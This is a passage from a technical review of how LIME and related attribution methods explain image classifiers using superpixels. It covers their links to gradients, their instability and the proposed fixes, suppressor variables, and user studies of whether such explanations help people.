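| 10 | 0.002 | 0.020 | 0.1 |

Regions that contain no part of the shape get a weight of 0, so with enough patterns the regions that contain it always rank first. But the size of a weight depends on how the segmentation cuts the shape. If even one pixel of the shape falls in a second region, the weight drops from 1 to 0.5. If the shape spans ten regions, only one pattern in 1,024 shows all of it. A sample of 1,000 patterns has a 38% chance of containing no such pattern, and then every weight is zero.

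The other simple case is a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel value x_u by a coefficient λ_u and adds up the results. The weight of a region is then

βⱼ = Σ λ_u (x_u − r_u)

where the sum runs over the pixels in the region and r_u is the replacement value. The kernel doesn't matter here. With black as the replacement value, the weight is exactly what the region contributes to the score.

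By default, LIME replaces a region with its mean colour, and the same formula can then give useless results. Take the earlier picture of four grey pixels, with the values 200 and 180 in the left region and 40 and 60 in the right. A classifier that adds up 0.001 times each value returns 0.48. If the replacement is black, the left region gets a weight of 0.38 and the right one 0.10. If it is the mean of each region, both get zero, because the pixels above the mean cancel those below it. The same happens with every linear classifier that multiplies all the pixels within a region by the same number. With the shape detector, a region also gets no weight if it is still bright enough after the software paints it in its mean colour.

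Garreau and Mardaoui regard these results as reassuring, and the results largely are for dark replacement values. But a weight of zero shows only that replacing a region made no difference on average, so the classifier may still use that region.

### The link with gradients

Most networks are far from linear, but the linear formula still helps to interpret their explanations. The obvious approach is to use the gradient in place of the coefficients λ_u. Garreau and Mardaoui give two reasons why the gradient at the photograph itself may be a poor choice. The score can rise and fall on the way from the photograph to the replacement image, and the gradient can be close to zero where a network is already confident. They therefore average the gradient along the straight line between the two images:

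βⱼ ≈ Σ (x_u − r_u) × (average gradient at pixel u)

Each term in this sum is the Integrated Gradients value for one pixel. If the approximation holds, LIME's weight for a superpixel is close to the sum of these values over its pixels.

To test this, Garreau and Mardaoui explained predictions for 1,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10 with both methods and compared the five regions that each method ranked highest. The table gives the Jaccard coefficient of the two lists, which would be about 0.05 if one list were random.

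| Layers in the network | Accuracy | Overlap of the top five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 0.99 |
| 4 | 67% | 0.81 |
| 8 | 69% | 0.75 |
| 12 | 70% | 0.71 |

For larger photographs and the MobileNetV2 network, the overlap was 0.43, equivalent to three shared regions out of five. For Inception v3, about a third of the regions matched. The two methods agree far more often than they would by chance, but less often for complex networks, and their weights differ considerably. The agreement disappears for a random forest, because its score changes only in jumps. Its gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, while LIME can still give its inputs substantial weights.

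Where the link holds, LIME's weights summarize the classifier's behavior along the whole path from the photograph to an image made of replacement values, not just near the photograph.

### Two meanings of "near"

An altered input can be near the original because few of its parts are switched off or because its values have changed only slightly. *On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues, 2021) shows how much these two kinds of nearness can differ. If the explained row of a table is (1, 1, 1), the row (1, 1, 10000) has one part switched off and the row (1, 2, 2) has two, so LIME's kernel for tables gives more weight to (1, 1, 10000).

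Their main example has two inputs:

- f = 2x₂² if x₁ is above 0
- f = −x₂² otherwise

The first input only determines which formula applies. Suppose that both inputs are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, that x₂ is 2, and that x₁ is positive, so that the score is 8. The Shapley value of x₁ then follows in five steps:

1. With neither input known, the average score is 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.
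2. With only x₁ known, it is 2, because x₂² averages 1.
3. With only x₂ known, it is the average of 8 and −4, which is also 2.
4. With both known, it is 8.
5. The first input therefore adds 1.5 if it comes first and 6 if it comes second, and its Shapley value is 3.75.

The calculation uses only the sign of x₁, so the value is 3.75 whether x₁ is 0.01 or 3. The weights from LIME for tables are also the same in both cases. But when x₁ is 0.01, decreasing it by 0.02 would change the score from 8 to −4, while when x₁ is 3, no small change in it affects the score.

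The plain gradient is zero in both cases, so it can't distinguish them either. An explanation has to use points some distance from the input to detect the boundary. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues propose *Neighbourhood SHAP*, which draws the replacement values from data near the explained input instead of from the whole dataset. In a simplified version, x₂ stays at 2 and a random value within 0.5 of x₁ replaces it. When x₁ starts at 0.1, 40% of the replacements fall below zero and the average score is 3.2, so x₁ gets credit for the other 4.8. When x₁ starts at 3, no replacement crosses the boundary, so x₁ gets no credit.

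Another of their examples is a rule that returns x₃ if x₁ or x₂ is above 1, and 0 otherwise. All three inputs are 1.001, so the first two barely meet the condition. The data are spread evenly between −2 and 2.

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.028 | 0.018 | 0.624 |
| SHAP | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.819 |
| Neighbourhood SHAP | 0.063 | 0.074 | 0.079 |

LIME and SHAP give nearly all the credit to x₃, which is reasonable if an absent input could have any value in the data. Close to the explained input, small decreases in both x₁ and x₂ would reduce the output to zero, while a small change in x₃ would hardly change it. Neighbourhood SHAP reflects this by giving the three inputs similar credit.

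Both results are correct, but they measure different things. Shapley values are additive, so the ordinary value is exactly the sum of the value for the neighbourhood and a remainder that reflects the more distant data. For x₁ = 3 in the simplified calculation, all the credit would be in the remainder.

Another option is to fit a linear model to nearby values. In the example with x₁ and x₂, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues found that such a model gave x₁ a positive weight when x₁ was just below zero. They call this misleading because the negative value of x₁ had lowered the score. But the weight is correct as a slope, since raising x₁ slightly would raise the score.

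C-LIME and SmoothGrad sample the neighbourhood of an image by adding small amounts of noise to its pixels. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that C-LIME's weights also converge as the sample grows. With normally distributed noise, the slopes of the best linear fit equal the average gradient over the neighbourhood, which SmoothGrad computes directly. The user must choose how much noise to add. Tan and colleagues found that explanations matched the classifier best at distances somewhat larger than the standard deviation of the noise, and that the best distance depended on the distribution of the noise.

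### Why repeated runs disagree

Even if the neighbourhood suits the question, LIME only estimates the weights from a random sample. Each weight is roughly the difference between two averages, each over half of the patterns. If the scores scatter around the linear model with a standard deviation of s, a weight's typical error is about 2s/√n for n patterns. With s = 0.2 and 1,000 patterns, the typical error is 0.013.

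An error of 0.013 is harmless for a region with a weight of 0.5. But if 72 regions contribute equally to a score of 0.90, each has a weight of only 0.0125, and the five that the software highlights are largely random. Dividing the picture into more regions makes the problem worse, as the tests on scanned documents showed. Drawing more patterns reduces the error, but halving it takes four times as many.

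Running a large network on enough patterns can take too long. *BayLIME* (Zhao, Huang et al., 2020) describes an application that needs an explanation within 20 seconds, which allowed only about 100 patterns in the paper's setup. With that many patterns, three runs on the same photograph of a Bernese mountain dog highlighted noticeably different regions.

Limiting the length of an explanation also makes it less stable, because a small change in the sample can change which features are included. Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, ran LIME 100 times on one prediction by a random forest of 500 trees trained on breast cancer data. Each run drew 1,000 samples and used the Lasso to select five features. Only three features appeared in every run, and even their order varied.

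#### A kernel that is too narrow

Tan and colleagues trace much of LIME's instability to the locality kernel. In their analysis, a pattern with k regions missing has the weight exp(−k/σ²), and σ is 0.25. This is the same width that the LIME package uses for images, but the package measures distance differently, and the weights have almost nothing in common. For 20 regions, they are:

| Regions missing | Kernel in Tan and colleagues' analysis | Default kernel in the package |
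|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁷ | 0.99 |
| 5 | 2 × 10⁻³⁵ | 0.87 |
| 10 | 3 × 10⁻⁷⁰ | 0.50 |
| 15 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰⁵ | 0.14 |

With the narrow kernel, only the complete photograph and copies with almost nothing missing could influence the fit, but random sampling rarely produces them. With 20 regions, about one pattern in 50,000 has at most one region missing. In a sample of 1,000, the most complete pattern typically has about three regions missing and a weight of around 10⁻²¹.

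The ridge penalty on large weights then dominates the fit. An error of 0.9 adds practically nothing to the loss after multiplication by 10⁻²¹, so the loss is lowest when every region's weight is almost zero. The software still ranks these tiny weights, but they depend mainly on which regions happened to be visible in the one or two most complete patterns, and the next run will draw different patterns.

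Tan and colleagues measured the effect on 100 ImageNet photographs, using a ResNet-18 and ten runs per photograph. With σ = 0.25, the lists of the 20 highest-ranked regions had an average Jaccard coefficient of about 0.4, even with more than 2,000 patterns. R² was close to zero, so the linear model was almost constant. Removing the kernel made the results clearly more stable, and removing the penalty helped a little. At larger values of σ, neither change made much difference.

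These measurements probably don't describe the package's default settings, because the weights Tan and colleagues report for σ = 5 follow their own formula, not the package's. Someone who runs the package unchanged is more likely to have the opposite problem, a kernel so wide that the explanation is hardly local.

The proposed remedy, GLIME-Binomial, builds the kernel into the sampling. It switches each region on with a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−1/σ²)) and counts every pattern equally, whereas LIME draws patterns evenly and ignores most of them. With unlimited patterns, the two methods give the same result. With σ = 0.5, a region is missing about 2% of the time, so a picture with 60 regions usually loses at most two, which makes this a sensible way to study small departures from the photograph.

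Tan and colleagues report that GLIME-Binomial became stable with only 200 to 400 patterns at σ = 0.25, but at that setting their formula switches a region off about once in nine million draws. A few hundred patterns would almost certainly all be the complete photograph, and a fit to identical pictures gives the same answer every time but no information about the regions. Stability is therefore useful only alongside evidence that the explanation reflects the classifier.

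The GLIME paper also claims that GLIME-Binomial converges exponentially faster than LIME. The theorems behind this claim give a sufficient number of patterns for each method, but they don't prove that LIME needs that many.

### Other ways to stabilize the weights

S-LIME, the method that Zhou and colleagues propose, draws more samples only when the choice of a feature is uncertain. It follows the Lasso as it adds features one by one:

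1. Find the two candidates that correlate most strongly with the part of the scores that the model doesn't yet explain.
2. Test whether the leading candidate would probably still lead in a new sample.
3. If so, add it and move on to the next feature. If not, calculate how many samples the test needs, draw them and start again.

The required number of samples is n' = n × (Z_α/Z_p)², where Z_p measures how clear the current lead is and Z_α is the value Z_p must reach. For 95% confidence, Z_α is 1.645. If the lead after 1,000 samples has a Z_p of 0.8, the method needs about 4,200 samples.

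When two features matter equally, S-LIME cannot reliably rank one above the other however many samples it draws, so it stops sampling at a fixed limit. Tan and colleagues also object that the added stability requires much more computing time. A user could learn more from being told that two features are tied than from getting the same one of them in every run.

BayLIME, from Zhao and colleagues, instead combines the new sample with an earlier estimate. For a single feature and a constant kernel, the combined weight is approximately

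[λ/(λ + αwn)] × μ₀ + [αwn/(λ + αwn)] × β

Here μ₀ is the earlier estimate, and λ is the number of samples it counts as. The new estimate, β, comes from n samples with kernel weight w and precision α. Suppose μ₀ is 0.50 and the two estimates have equal weight. If two runs of LIME give 0.30 and 0.60, BayLIME gives 0.40 and 0.55, which halves the difference between the runs. Changing the kernel also affects the result less, because the earlier estimate doesn't depend on the kernel.

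The earlier estimate can come from explanations of similar inputs, from another explanation method, or from tests of the classifier. A good estimate adds information, but even a bad one makes the results steadier, so agreement between runs isn't evidence that the estimate is good. LIME's ridge penalty is equivalent to an earlier estimate of zero for every feature. When that estimate dominates, as it did with the narrow kernel, it can pull the coefficients toward zero.

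Some methods avoid the random sample or weight it differently. DLIME, as Tan and colleagues describe it, groups the training data and fits the explanation to the group nearest to the explained input. The explanation no longer varies between runs, but the real data may be too far from the input to give a good local approximation. ALIME addresses this by using a neural network to measure distances. In their 2025 survey, Knab and colleagues still name fidelity and stability among LIME's main challenges and warn that the number of variants can overwhelm users.

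### Inputs that only remove noise

A weight can be stable and describe the classifier accurately, yet mislead a reader about the world. Suppose one measurement, x₁ = s + d, contains a signal s and an unrelated disturbance d, and another, x₂ = d, contains only the disturbance. The correct predictor of the signal is x₁ − x₂, which gives x₂ a weight of −1 although x₂ alone carries no information about s.

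Statisticians call an input like x₂ a *suppressor variable*. Gjølbye and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts epilepsy from activity in one region of the brain and uses a probe in an unaffected region to subtract noise. If s = 2 and d = 3, the measurements are 5 and 3, and the predictor returns 2. With 0 as the replacement value, LIME gives the measurements weights of 5 and −3. A doctor could easily conclude from the −3 that the unaffected region is involved in the disease.

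In 2014, Haufe and colleagues proposed a correction for linear models that replaces each weight with the covariance between that input and the model's output, divided by the variance of the output. The corrected weight shows whether the input and the output vary together. Here the output is s, which varies with x₁ but not with x₂, so the corrected weights are 1 and 0.

PatternLocal extends this correction to explanations of single predictions:

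1. Fit a linear explanation model with LIME or a similar method.
2. Describe the training inputs in terms of the same parts.
3. Apply the explanation model to each of them.
4. For each part, compute the covariance with the explanation model's output, counting inputs near the explained one more heavily, and divide it by the variance of that output plus a penalty.

The second step is the reason why PatternLocal needs parts that all the inputs share, as in medical scans taken from standard angles.

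They illustrate the method with three inputs, x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d. The class depends on whether s₁ and s₂ have the same sign. At a point where s₁ = 2 and s₂ = 0.5, the local weights are proportional to 0.5, 2 and 1.5, so the suppressor x₃ seems more important than x₁. The correction reduces the weight of x₃ to zero and leaves the other two weights unchanged.

However, their derivation uses the covariances of the whole dataset, while the method computes them near the explained input. In the original example with two measurements, let s and d be normally distributed with a variance of 1, and let the kernel be a bell curve with a standard deviation of τ. The corrected weight of x₂ is then −1/(1 + τ²) times that of x₁. This ratio is −0.1 for τ = 3, −0.5 for τ = 1 and −0.8 for τ = 0.5. In a small neighbourhood, the two measurements no longer appear strongly correlated, so the disturbance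 they share can't be detected from the data. The correction therefore needs a wide neighbourhood, which makes the explanation less local.

#### Benchmark results

Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on artificial images whose relevant pixels they knew. One benchmark, XAI-TRIS, hides Tetris-like shapes in noise. PatternLocal did best when the class depended on a combination of two shapes. It also did best when the shapes could move and rotate, except in smooth noise, where simple edge-detecting filters matched or beat it. These main results used individual pixels as the parts.

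The other benchmark adds artificial lesions to brain scans. PatternLocal and LIME used SLIC superpixels on it. The first measure below is how far the importance would have to move to match the lesions, as a share of the largest possible distance. The second is the share of the importance that lies outside the lesions. Lower values are better for both.

| Method | Distance, all regions | Distance, importance above 0.9 | Share outside, all regions | Share outside, importance above 0.9 |
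|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.102 | 0.969 | 0.827 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.196 | 0.971 | 0.976 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.101 | 0.166 | 0.894 | 0.538 |
| Laplace edge filter | 0.131 | 0.185 | 0.956 | 1.000 |

With all regions included, PatternLocal barely improves on LIME, and both do worse than the other methods. PatternLocal has the shortest distance only after a threshold keeps just the most important regions. Gjølbye and colleagues consider this comparison more realistic because people usually look only at those regions. Even then, 83% of the importance PatternLocal assigns lies outside the lesions, partly because superpixels don't follow the lesions' outlines. Integrated Gradients assigns a smaller share outside the lesions, but its results vary greatly between scans.

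Gjølbye and colleagues also chose the methods' settings, such as the kernel width, by comparing explanations with the known answers on separate images. This allowed PatternLocal to use a neighbourhood wide enough for the correction to work. Users looking for unknown lesions could not choose settings this way, because they would not have the answers.

#### True of the model or true of the task

The original weight of a suppressor can be defended, because the predictor x₁ − x₂ does use x₂ and an explanation that gives x₂ a weight of zero hides this. Gjølbye and colleagues also want to remain faithful to the model, so they compute the covariances with the explanation model's output instead of the true labels, which would explain the task. But the covariances still depend on how the inputs vary together in the data. If the dataset contained a third measurement equal to s, the correction for linear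 models would give it a weight of 1 even if the predictor ignored it.

This is the same choice as the one between conditional and interventional attributions. A doctor who wants to know where the disease is has good reason to prefer the corrected weights, while an engineer who wants to know what happens if the noise probe fails needs the original ones. If the probe returned 0 instead of 3, the predictor's output would rise from 2 to 5.

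## What grouping gives the person who reads the explanation

A doctor or an engineer can only act on an attribution if they recognise the part of the input it belongs to. The case for grouping is that people can read, name and check a few recognisable parts, but not thousands of pixel weights. For example, a reader can call a superpixel "the snow" and mention it to a colleague. They can also cover the snow and run the classifier again, or ask whether snow should matter in telling a wolf from a dog.

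Answering that last question requires knowledge of animals rather than of neural networks, and Ribeiro and colleagues base much of their argument on readers having this kind of knowledge. In their flu example, the explanation lists sneezing and a headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, which a doctor can compare with what they know about the disease. They also cite a dataset in which the patient's ID number happened to correlate with the diagnosis. Such an error is very hard to find in the raw data, but an ID number would be clearly out of place in a short list of reasons.

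### The unit of explanation

Doshi-Velez and Kim call the basic units of an explanation *cognitive chunks*. *SWAG* (Hartley, Sidorov and colleagues, 2021) compares image methods by the size of these units. Grad-CAM takes its map from a late network layer with 14 by 14 or 7 by 7 cells, so each cell covers 16 by 16 or 32 by 32 pixels of the photograph, and the user can't change this size. Gradient maps score every pixel separately, and Hartley and colleagues consider single pixels too small to explain a decision comprehensibly. LIME and RISE let the user choose the size, but smaller units require more queries.

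Their own method, SWAG (Superpixels Weighted by Average Gradients), works as follows:

1. Divide the photograph into about 300 superpixels with SLIC.
2. Pass the score for the class backwards through the network to get a gradient for every pixel, and keep the largest absolute value of the three colour channels.
3. Give each superpixel the average of its pixels' values.

This takes 0.18 seconds per photograph with a ResNet-50, compared with 4.76 for LIME, though it requires access to the inside of the network.

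Using 300 superpixels is a compromise, because more superpixels improved the deletion score, but beyond 200 to 300 the maps became worse at locating the object. Hartley and colleagues add that small superpixels are harder for people to interpret. This is plausible, but they measured how well the maps located the object and did not test people's understanding.

Grouping also worsened the deletion score. On ImageNet with the ResNet-50, SWAG scored 0.119 and LIME 0.125, while the ungrouped gradient map scored 0.074 (lower is better). The ungrouped map beat every region-based method on all four datasets and both networks. The order reversed in a second test, which removes the important pixels from every image in the dataset and trains a new network on what remains. On photographs of birds, SWAG scored 0.173 and the ungrouped map 0.231 (lower is again better). Hartley and colleagues describe the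 gradients as overly precise. Removing scattered pixels probably leaves enough information in the neighbouring ones for a new network to learn from.

### What user studies measure

A study with human participants can measure whether an explanation looks sensible to them, whether it helps them predict the classifier's outputs, or whether it helps them catch a faulty classifier. An explanation can do well on one measure and poorly on another. A list of words that matches the reader's own reasons looks sensible even if it doesn't help them predict the next output. And one absurd word may be enough for a reader to reject a classifier whose outputs they still couldn't predict.

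| Experiment | Participants | Comparison | Outcome measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf, 2016 | 27 graduate students | Same people before and after explanations | Catching a faulty classifier |
| Choosing a text classifier, 2016 | 100 crowd workers per setting | LIME and a simpler method | Catching a faulty classifier |
| Removing words, 2016 | Crowd workers in three rounds | Two ways of selecting documents | Repairing a faulty classifier |
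| Dividing credit in two stories, 2017 | 30 and 52 people | SHAP, LIME and DeepLIFT | Looking sensible |
| Reviews and incomes, 2020 | 32 undergraduates | Same people before and after explanations | Predicting the classifier |
| Rating image regions, 2024 | 87 people | Five segmentations | Looking sensible |

### Catching a faulty classifier

For the husky and wolf study, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier. In its 20 training photographs, all of the wolves and none of the huskies stood in snow. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

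The participants had all taken a graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten predictions without explanations. The classifier had misclassified two of the photographs, a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. The participants said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it told the animals apart, then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered again. Three evaluators judged whether each answer mentioned snow or the background.

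| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but the study had no control group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations, and a second look at the two errors might also have helped some participants. The study didn't include a reliable classifier either, so it can't show whether explanations would have made people distrust one.

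*LIMEtree* also argues that the weight LIME gives to snow may be unreliable, because filling a patch of snow with its mean colour produces an off-white patch that still resembles snow. This doesn't undermine the participants' conclusion, since the 60 further photographs had already shown that the classifier relied on snow. A replacement that still looks like snow is more likely to hide the snow's importance than exaggerate it, so LIME with mean colours might miss such a fault in a classifier nobody had examined beforehand.

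The second experiment used the newsgroup messages about Christianity and atheism. One classifier was trained on the original messages and the other on a version without many of the misleading words. The first was more accurate on newsgroup messages (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on a new collection of web pages about the same subjects (57.3% against 69.0%). Crowd workers without expertise in machine learning compared six-word explanations for six messages and chose the classifier they expected to do better in the real world. Most chose correctly in every setting, whereas someone relying on newsgroup accuracy would have chosen wrongly. More workers chose correctly with LIME than with a method that removes words one after another.

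The choice of messages also mattered. Ribeiro and colleagues selected some sets at random and others with *submodular pick*, which looks for a few messages whose explanations together cover as many important words as possible without repetition. Submodular pick greatly improved people's choices. It relies on words like "Posting" being the same in every message. Different images don't share superpixels in this way, and Ribeiro and colleagues left the procedure for images to future work.

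In the third experiment, crowd workers repaired the worse of the two classifiers. Ten people each looked at ten explained messages and marked words that the classifier should not use. Ribeiro and colleagues retrained the classifier once for each person, without the words that person had marked. They had five more people review each of the ten new versions in the same way, then repeated the step to obtain 250 classifiers. Accuracy on the web pages rose, and each round took a person 3.6 minutes on average. With submodular pick, people removed about 200 words along each path, and at least half of the people had selected 174 of them.

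All three experiments support using LIME to find faults. None of them compared explanations made of words or regions with ungrouped ones, so it's unclear how much of the benefit came from grouping. The faults were also easy to recognise once a reader saw them. This would be harder for a reader who doesn't know which features are legitimate, such as in a medical scan.

### Predicting the classifier

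In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested whether explanations help people predict what a model will do. The participants were students who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. One of the two models classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from census-type records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

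Hase and Bansal used two kinds of test. In the *forward* test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output for new inputs. They studied the same 16 again, now with explanations, and repeated the test. In the *counterfactual* test, participants saw an input with the model's prediction and predicted the model's output for an edited version, first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one. Hase and Bansal balanced the inputs so that the models were wrong as often as they were right. A participant who simply gave the true label would therefore do no better than chance.

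The table combines both tests and gives the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Data | Average accuracy before | Change with LIME | Change with Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 62.7% | +1.0 (±9.6) | +1.7 (±9.4) |
| Incomes | 70.7% | +11.3 (±8.8) | +5.0 (±8.6) |

LIME's gain on incomes is the only clear one across five methods and two datasets. Its p-value is 0.014, so a change this large would be unlikely by chance in a single comparison. With ten independent comparisons, however, at least one result this strong would occur about 13% of the time even if no method helped. The intervals are also too wide to rule out a useful effect on reviews, and Hase and Bansal themselves recommend caution.

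One review shows how a word-based explanation can fail. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. Replacing "bittersweet", "rich" and "human" with "teary", "vibrant" and "devoid" changed the prediction to negative. LIME had given each of its five words a weight below 0.04 and set the constant φ₀ to 0.91. Its linear model would still give 0.91 with all five words removed, so a reader had no reason to expect the change. Only 7 of 13 answers were correct after the explanations, and no method had improved on the answers given before the explanations.

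*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes similar experiments with image classifiers, in which people study a few explained predictions and then predict the classifier's output for new images. One experiment reuses an earlier bias-detection task. Its 242 participants each train on five images and are then tested on seven new ones. People who rely only on their own knowledge of the subject do badly at this task. In another case, participants were worse at predicting the classifier's output with uninformative explanations than with none.

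Improvement in a before-and-after comparison can also come from practice rather than understanding. *VisionLogic* (2025), which explains predictions through visual concepts instead of superpixels, avoids this problem by training some participants with explanations and a control group without them. Both groups then predict the classifier's output from the images alone. In Hase and Bansal's study, the small changes for most methods suggest that practice alone added little.

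### Looking sensible

Hase and Bansal also asked their participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction. LIME received the highest average rating in both domains, 4.78 for reviews and 5.36 for incomes, although it had made no clear difference to people's predictions on reviews. Ratings had no detectable connection with correct answers. For reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. This is a good reason not to use ratings in place of a test, though it doesn't prove that they are worthless.

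Lundberg and Lee compared SHAP with people's own attributions, assuming that a good explanation should agree with the one given by people who understand the model. Their participants knew the rule behind each result, but the readers of a real explanation don't, and they did not test whether SHAP would help such readers work it out.

Many newer studies of image regions also measure preference, as in the ratings of SAM's outlines and the rankings in the ShapBPT study. In *MorphoSHAP*, Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi (2026) report that users found the shape-based explanations easy to use and preferred them to standard ones. Such preferences still matter, since people won't use explanations they find confusing.

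### What a region can hide

Each region gets a single number, even if some parts of it matter more than others. In a scanned document, an identification code can therefore be lumped together with the text around it. SWAG averages the gradients in each superpixel, which dilutes small details. If 10 of a superpixel's 200 pixels have a gradient of 1 and the rest have 0, the superpixel gets 0.05. A smaller superpixel with only those 10 pixels would get 1. Hartley and colleagues therefore also built superpixels from the gradients instead of the colours. When they used these in LIME, its deletion score with a ResNet-50 improved from 0.126 to 0.099.

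Smaller regions are not always better. On photographs of dogs, LIME had a better deletion score than SWAG with the ResNet-50. Hartley and colleagues suggest that LIME's larger regions matched the whole head, while SWAG concentrated on the eyes and mouth. The right size therefore depends on what the classifier responds to, which the user doesn't know in advance.

The sharp borders of superpixels also suggest more precision than the method has. The segmentation draws them along changes in colour before LIME queries the classifier. LIME then switches each superpixel on or off only as a whole, so its results don't show whether the important area ends at the border. The classifier may even respond to the edge itself, which is a contrast between two superpixels.

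The classifier may not treat a region that a person recognises as a single unit. *LIMEtree* reports two neighbouring segments of the Eskimo dog photograph with LIME weights of about 0.4 and 0.3. When only the first was left unpainted, the probability was 77%, and restoring the second raised it to 81%. The second segment's weight suggests a rise of about 30 points, not 4. A reader who treated the two segments as independent reasons would predict the classifier's output badly.

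### Other ways to choose the parts

RISE has no fixed regions. It hides parts of the photograph with random masks drawn at a lower resolution, and gives every pixel its own weight. The resulting map fades out gradually instead of having hard borders, which better reflects how precisely the method can locate what matters. But the coarse masks limit the map's detail, and the reader has to decide where one part ends and the next begins. In the comparison by Hartley and colleagues, RISE's deletion score was almost the same as LIME's with a ResNet-50 (0.124 against 0.125 for LIME) and worse with VGG-16 (0.116 against 0.105). RISE also took 17.5 seconds per photograph with the ResNet-50, more than three times as long as LIME.

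Another answer is to use several levels of detail at once. XRAI divides the photograph into several overlapping sets of superpixels, extends each region by five pixels to include its edges, and weights the regions with Integrated Gradients. It then merges the levels into one map, so each part of the photograph can be highlighted at the size that fits it.

MorphoSHAP keeps the levels separate and names the parts. At each level of brightness, its algorithm finds connected areas that are darker or lighter than that level and fills their holes. Any two of these shapes are either separate or nested, as a pupil lies inside an eye. The method labels each shape with one of eight sizes and one of six geometric types, such as "circle" or "elongated", and estimates its Shapley value with Kernel SHAP. A reader can then learn that a prediction rested mainly on a large elongated structure and a small circle.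 The labels describe the same sizes and types in every image, so Prabhakaran and colleagues can add up the contributions of small circles over a whole class, although a small circle may be an eye in one photograph and a wheel nut in another.

The nesting also affects the weights. In MorphoSHAP's mapping function, a pixel stays visible as long as any shape that contains it is on. Suppose a classifier returns 1 when the pupil is visible and 0 otherwise, and the only shapes are the pupil and the whole eye. Switching on either shape reveals the pupil, so each gets a Shapley value of 0.5. The heatmap adds the values of the shapes that contain each pixel, which gives 1 inside the pupil and 0.5 in the rest of the eye, although that area doesn't affect the classifier's output.

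A user can also choose the parts. *LIMEtree* argues that no single explanation suits everyone and that people should be able to question the classifier themselves. Someone who suspects that the classifier relies on the snow could outline all of it as one region instead of hoping the segmentation does so. But people will mostly test what they already suspect.

*LIMEtree* adjusts its regression trees to answer questions like "what if this part were missing?" accurately. For each leaf, it finds the picture with the fewest hidden regions and replaces the leaf's average with the classifier's score for that picture. In the dog example, the leaf for "face without ears" changes from 0.425 to 0.45, the score when only the ears are hidden. The answer is still approximate for other pictures in the same leaf, such as the one with the grass hidden too, for which the classifier returns 0.40.

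### Grouping in gradient maps

Grouping can also make explanations more stable in methods that don't use on/off patterns. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *A Super-pixel-based Approach to the Stable Interpretation of Neural Networks* that two networks trained for the same task can have very different gradient maps for the same photograph. They average each map within superpixels, much as SWAG does. On two public image collections, this made the maps of separately trained networks considerably more similar.

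Averaging gradients over a region reduces their error because random differences between pixels partly cancel. Suppose a trained network's gradients differ from those of an ideal network, trained on unlimited data, by 0.3, −0.1, −0.3 and 0.5 at the four pixels of a region. The sum of the squared differences is 0.44. After averaging, the difference is 0.1 at every pixel, and the sum of the squares falls to 0.04. Gong and colleagues prove that grouping never increases this squared error. For each region, the error falls by the number of pixels times the variance of the differences within the region.

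This proof does not make a map informative, because it compares the averaged map of one network with the averaged map of another. Treating the entire photograph as one region would satisfy it perfectly and show nothing. Gong and colleagues therefore also tested whether the maps still identified the pixels that matter, using 200 ImageNet photographs. The table gives deletion and insertion scores in per cent:

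| Method | Deletion, pixels | Deletion, superpixels | Insertion, pixels | Insertion, superpixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 14.0 | 13.8 | 54.2 | 62.9 |
| Integrated Gradients | 11.3 | 13.4 | 60.5 | 64.4 |
| SmoothGrad | 11.1 | 11.1 | 60.3 | 63.7 |
| Sparsified SmoothGrad | 14.9 | 13.7 | 61.9 | 61.6 |

Superpixels improved the insertion score for three of the four methods and had mixed effects on deletion. An equal number of square patches gave clearly worse deletion scores, between 18.5 and 21.4, so the gain did not come from averaging alone.

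*Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (2025) uses superpixels for a different purpose, to select a part of the image that is enough for the prediction. Selecting single pixels can produce a highly fragmented result, so the superpixel version selects whole regions, which gives the reader a few connected areas. It keeps a region if a large enough share of its pixels have attributions above a threshold, and searches for the highest threshold at which the kept regions still produce the original class.

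Stability matters more to some readers than to others. Gong and colleagues point out that differences between networks are less of a problem for someone debugging a particular network, who needs to see its peculiarities, than for a scientist who hopes to learn about the subject of the images. The best number of groups also depends on the purpose. Gong and colleagues recommend 1,000 to 2,000 per photograph, or about 25 to 50 pixels per group in a 224 by 224 image. Groups of this size can make a heatmap more stable, but there are far too many for a person to name and check one by one.
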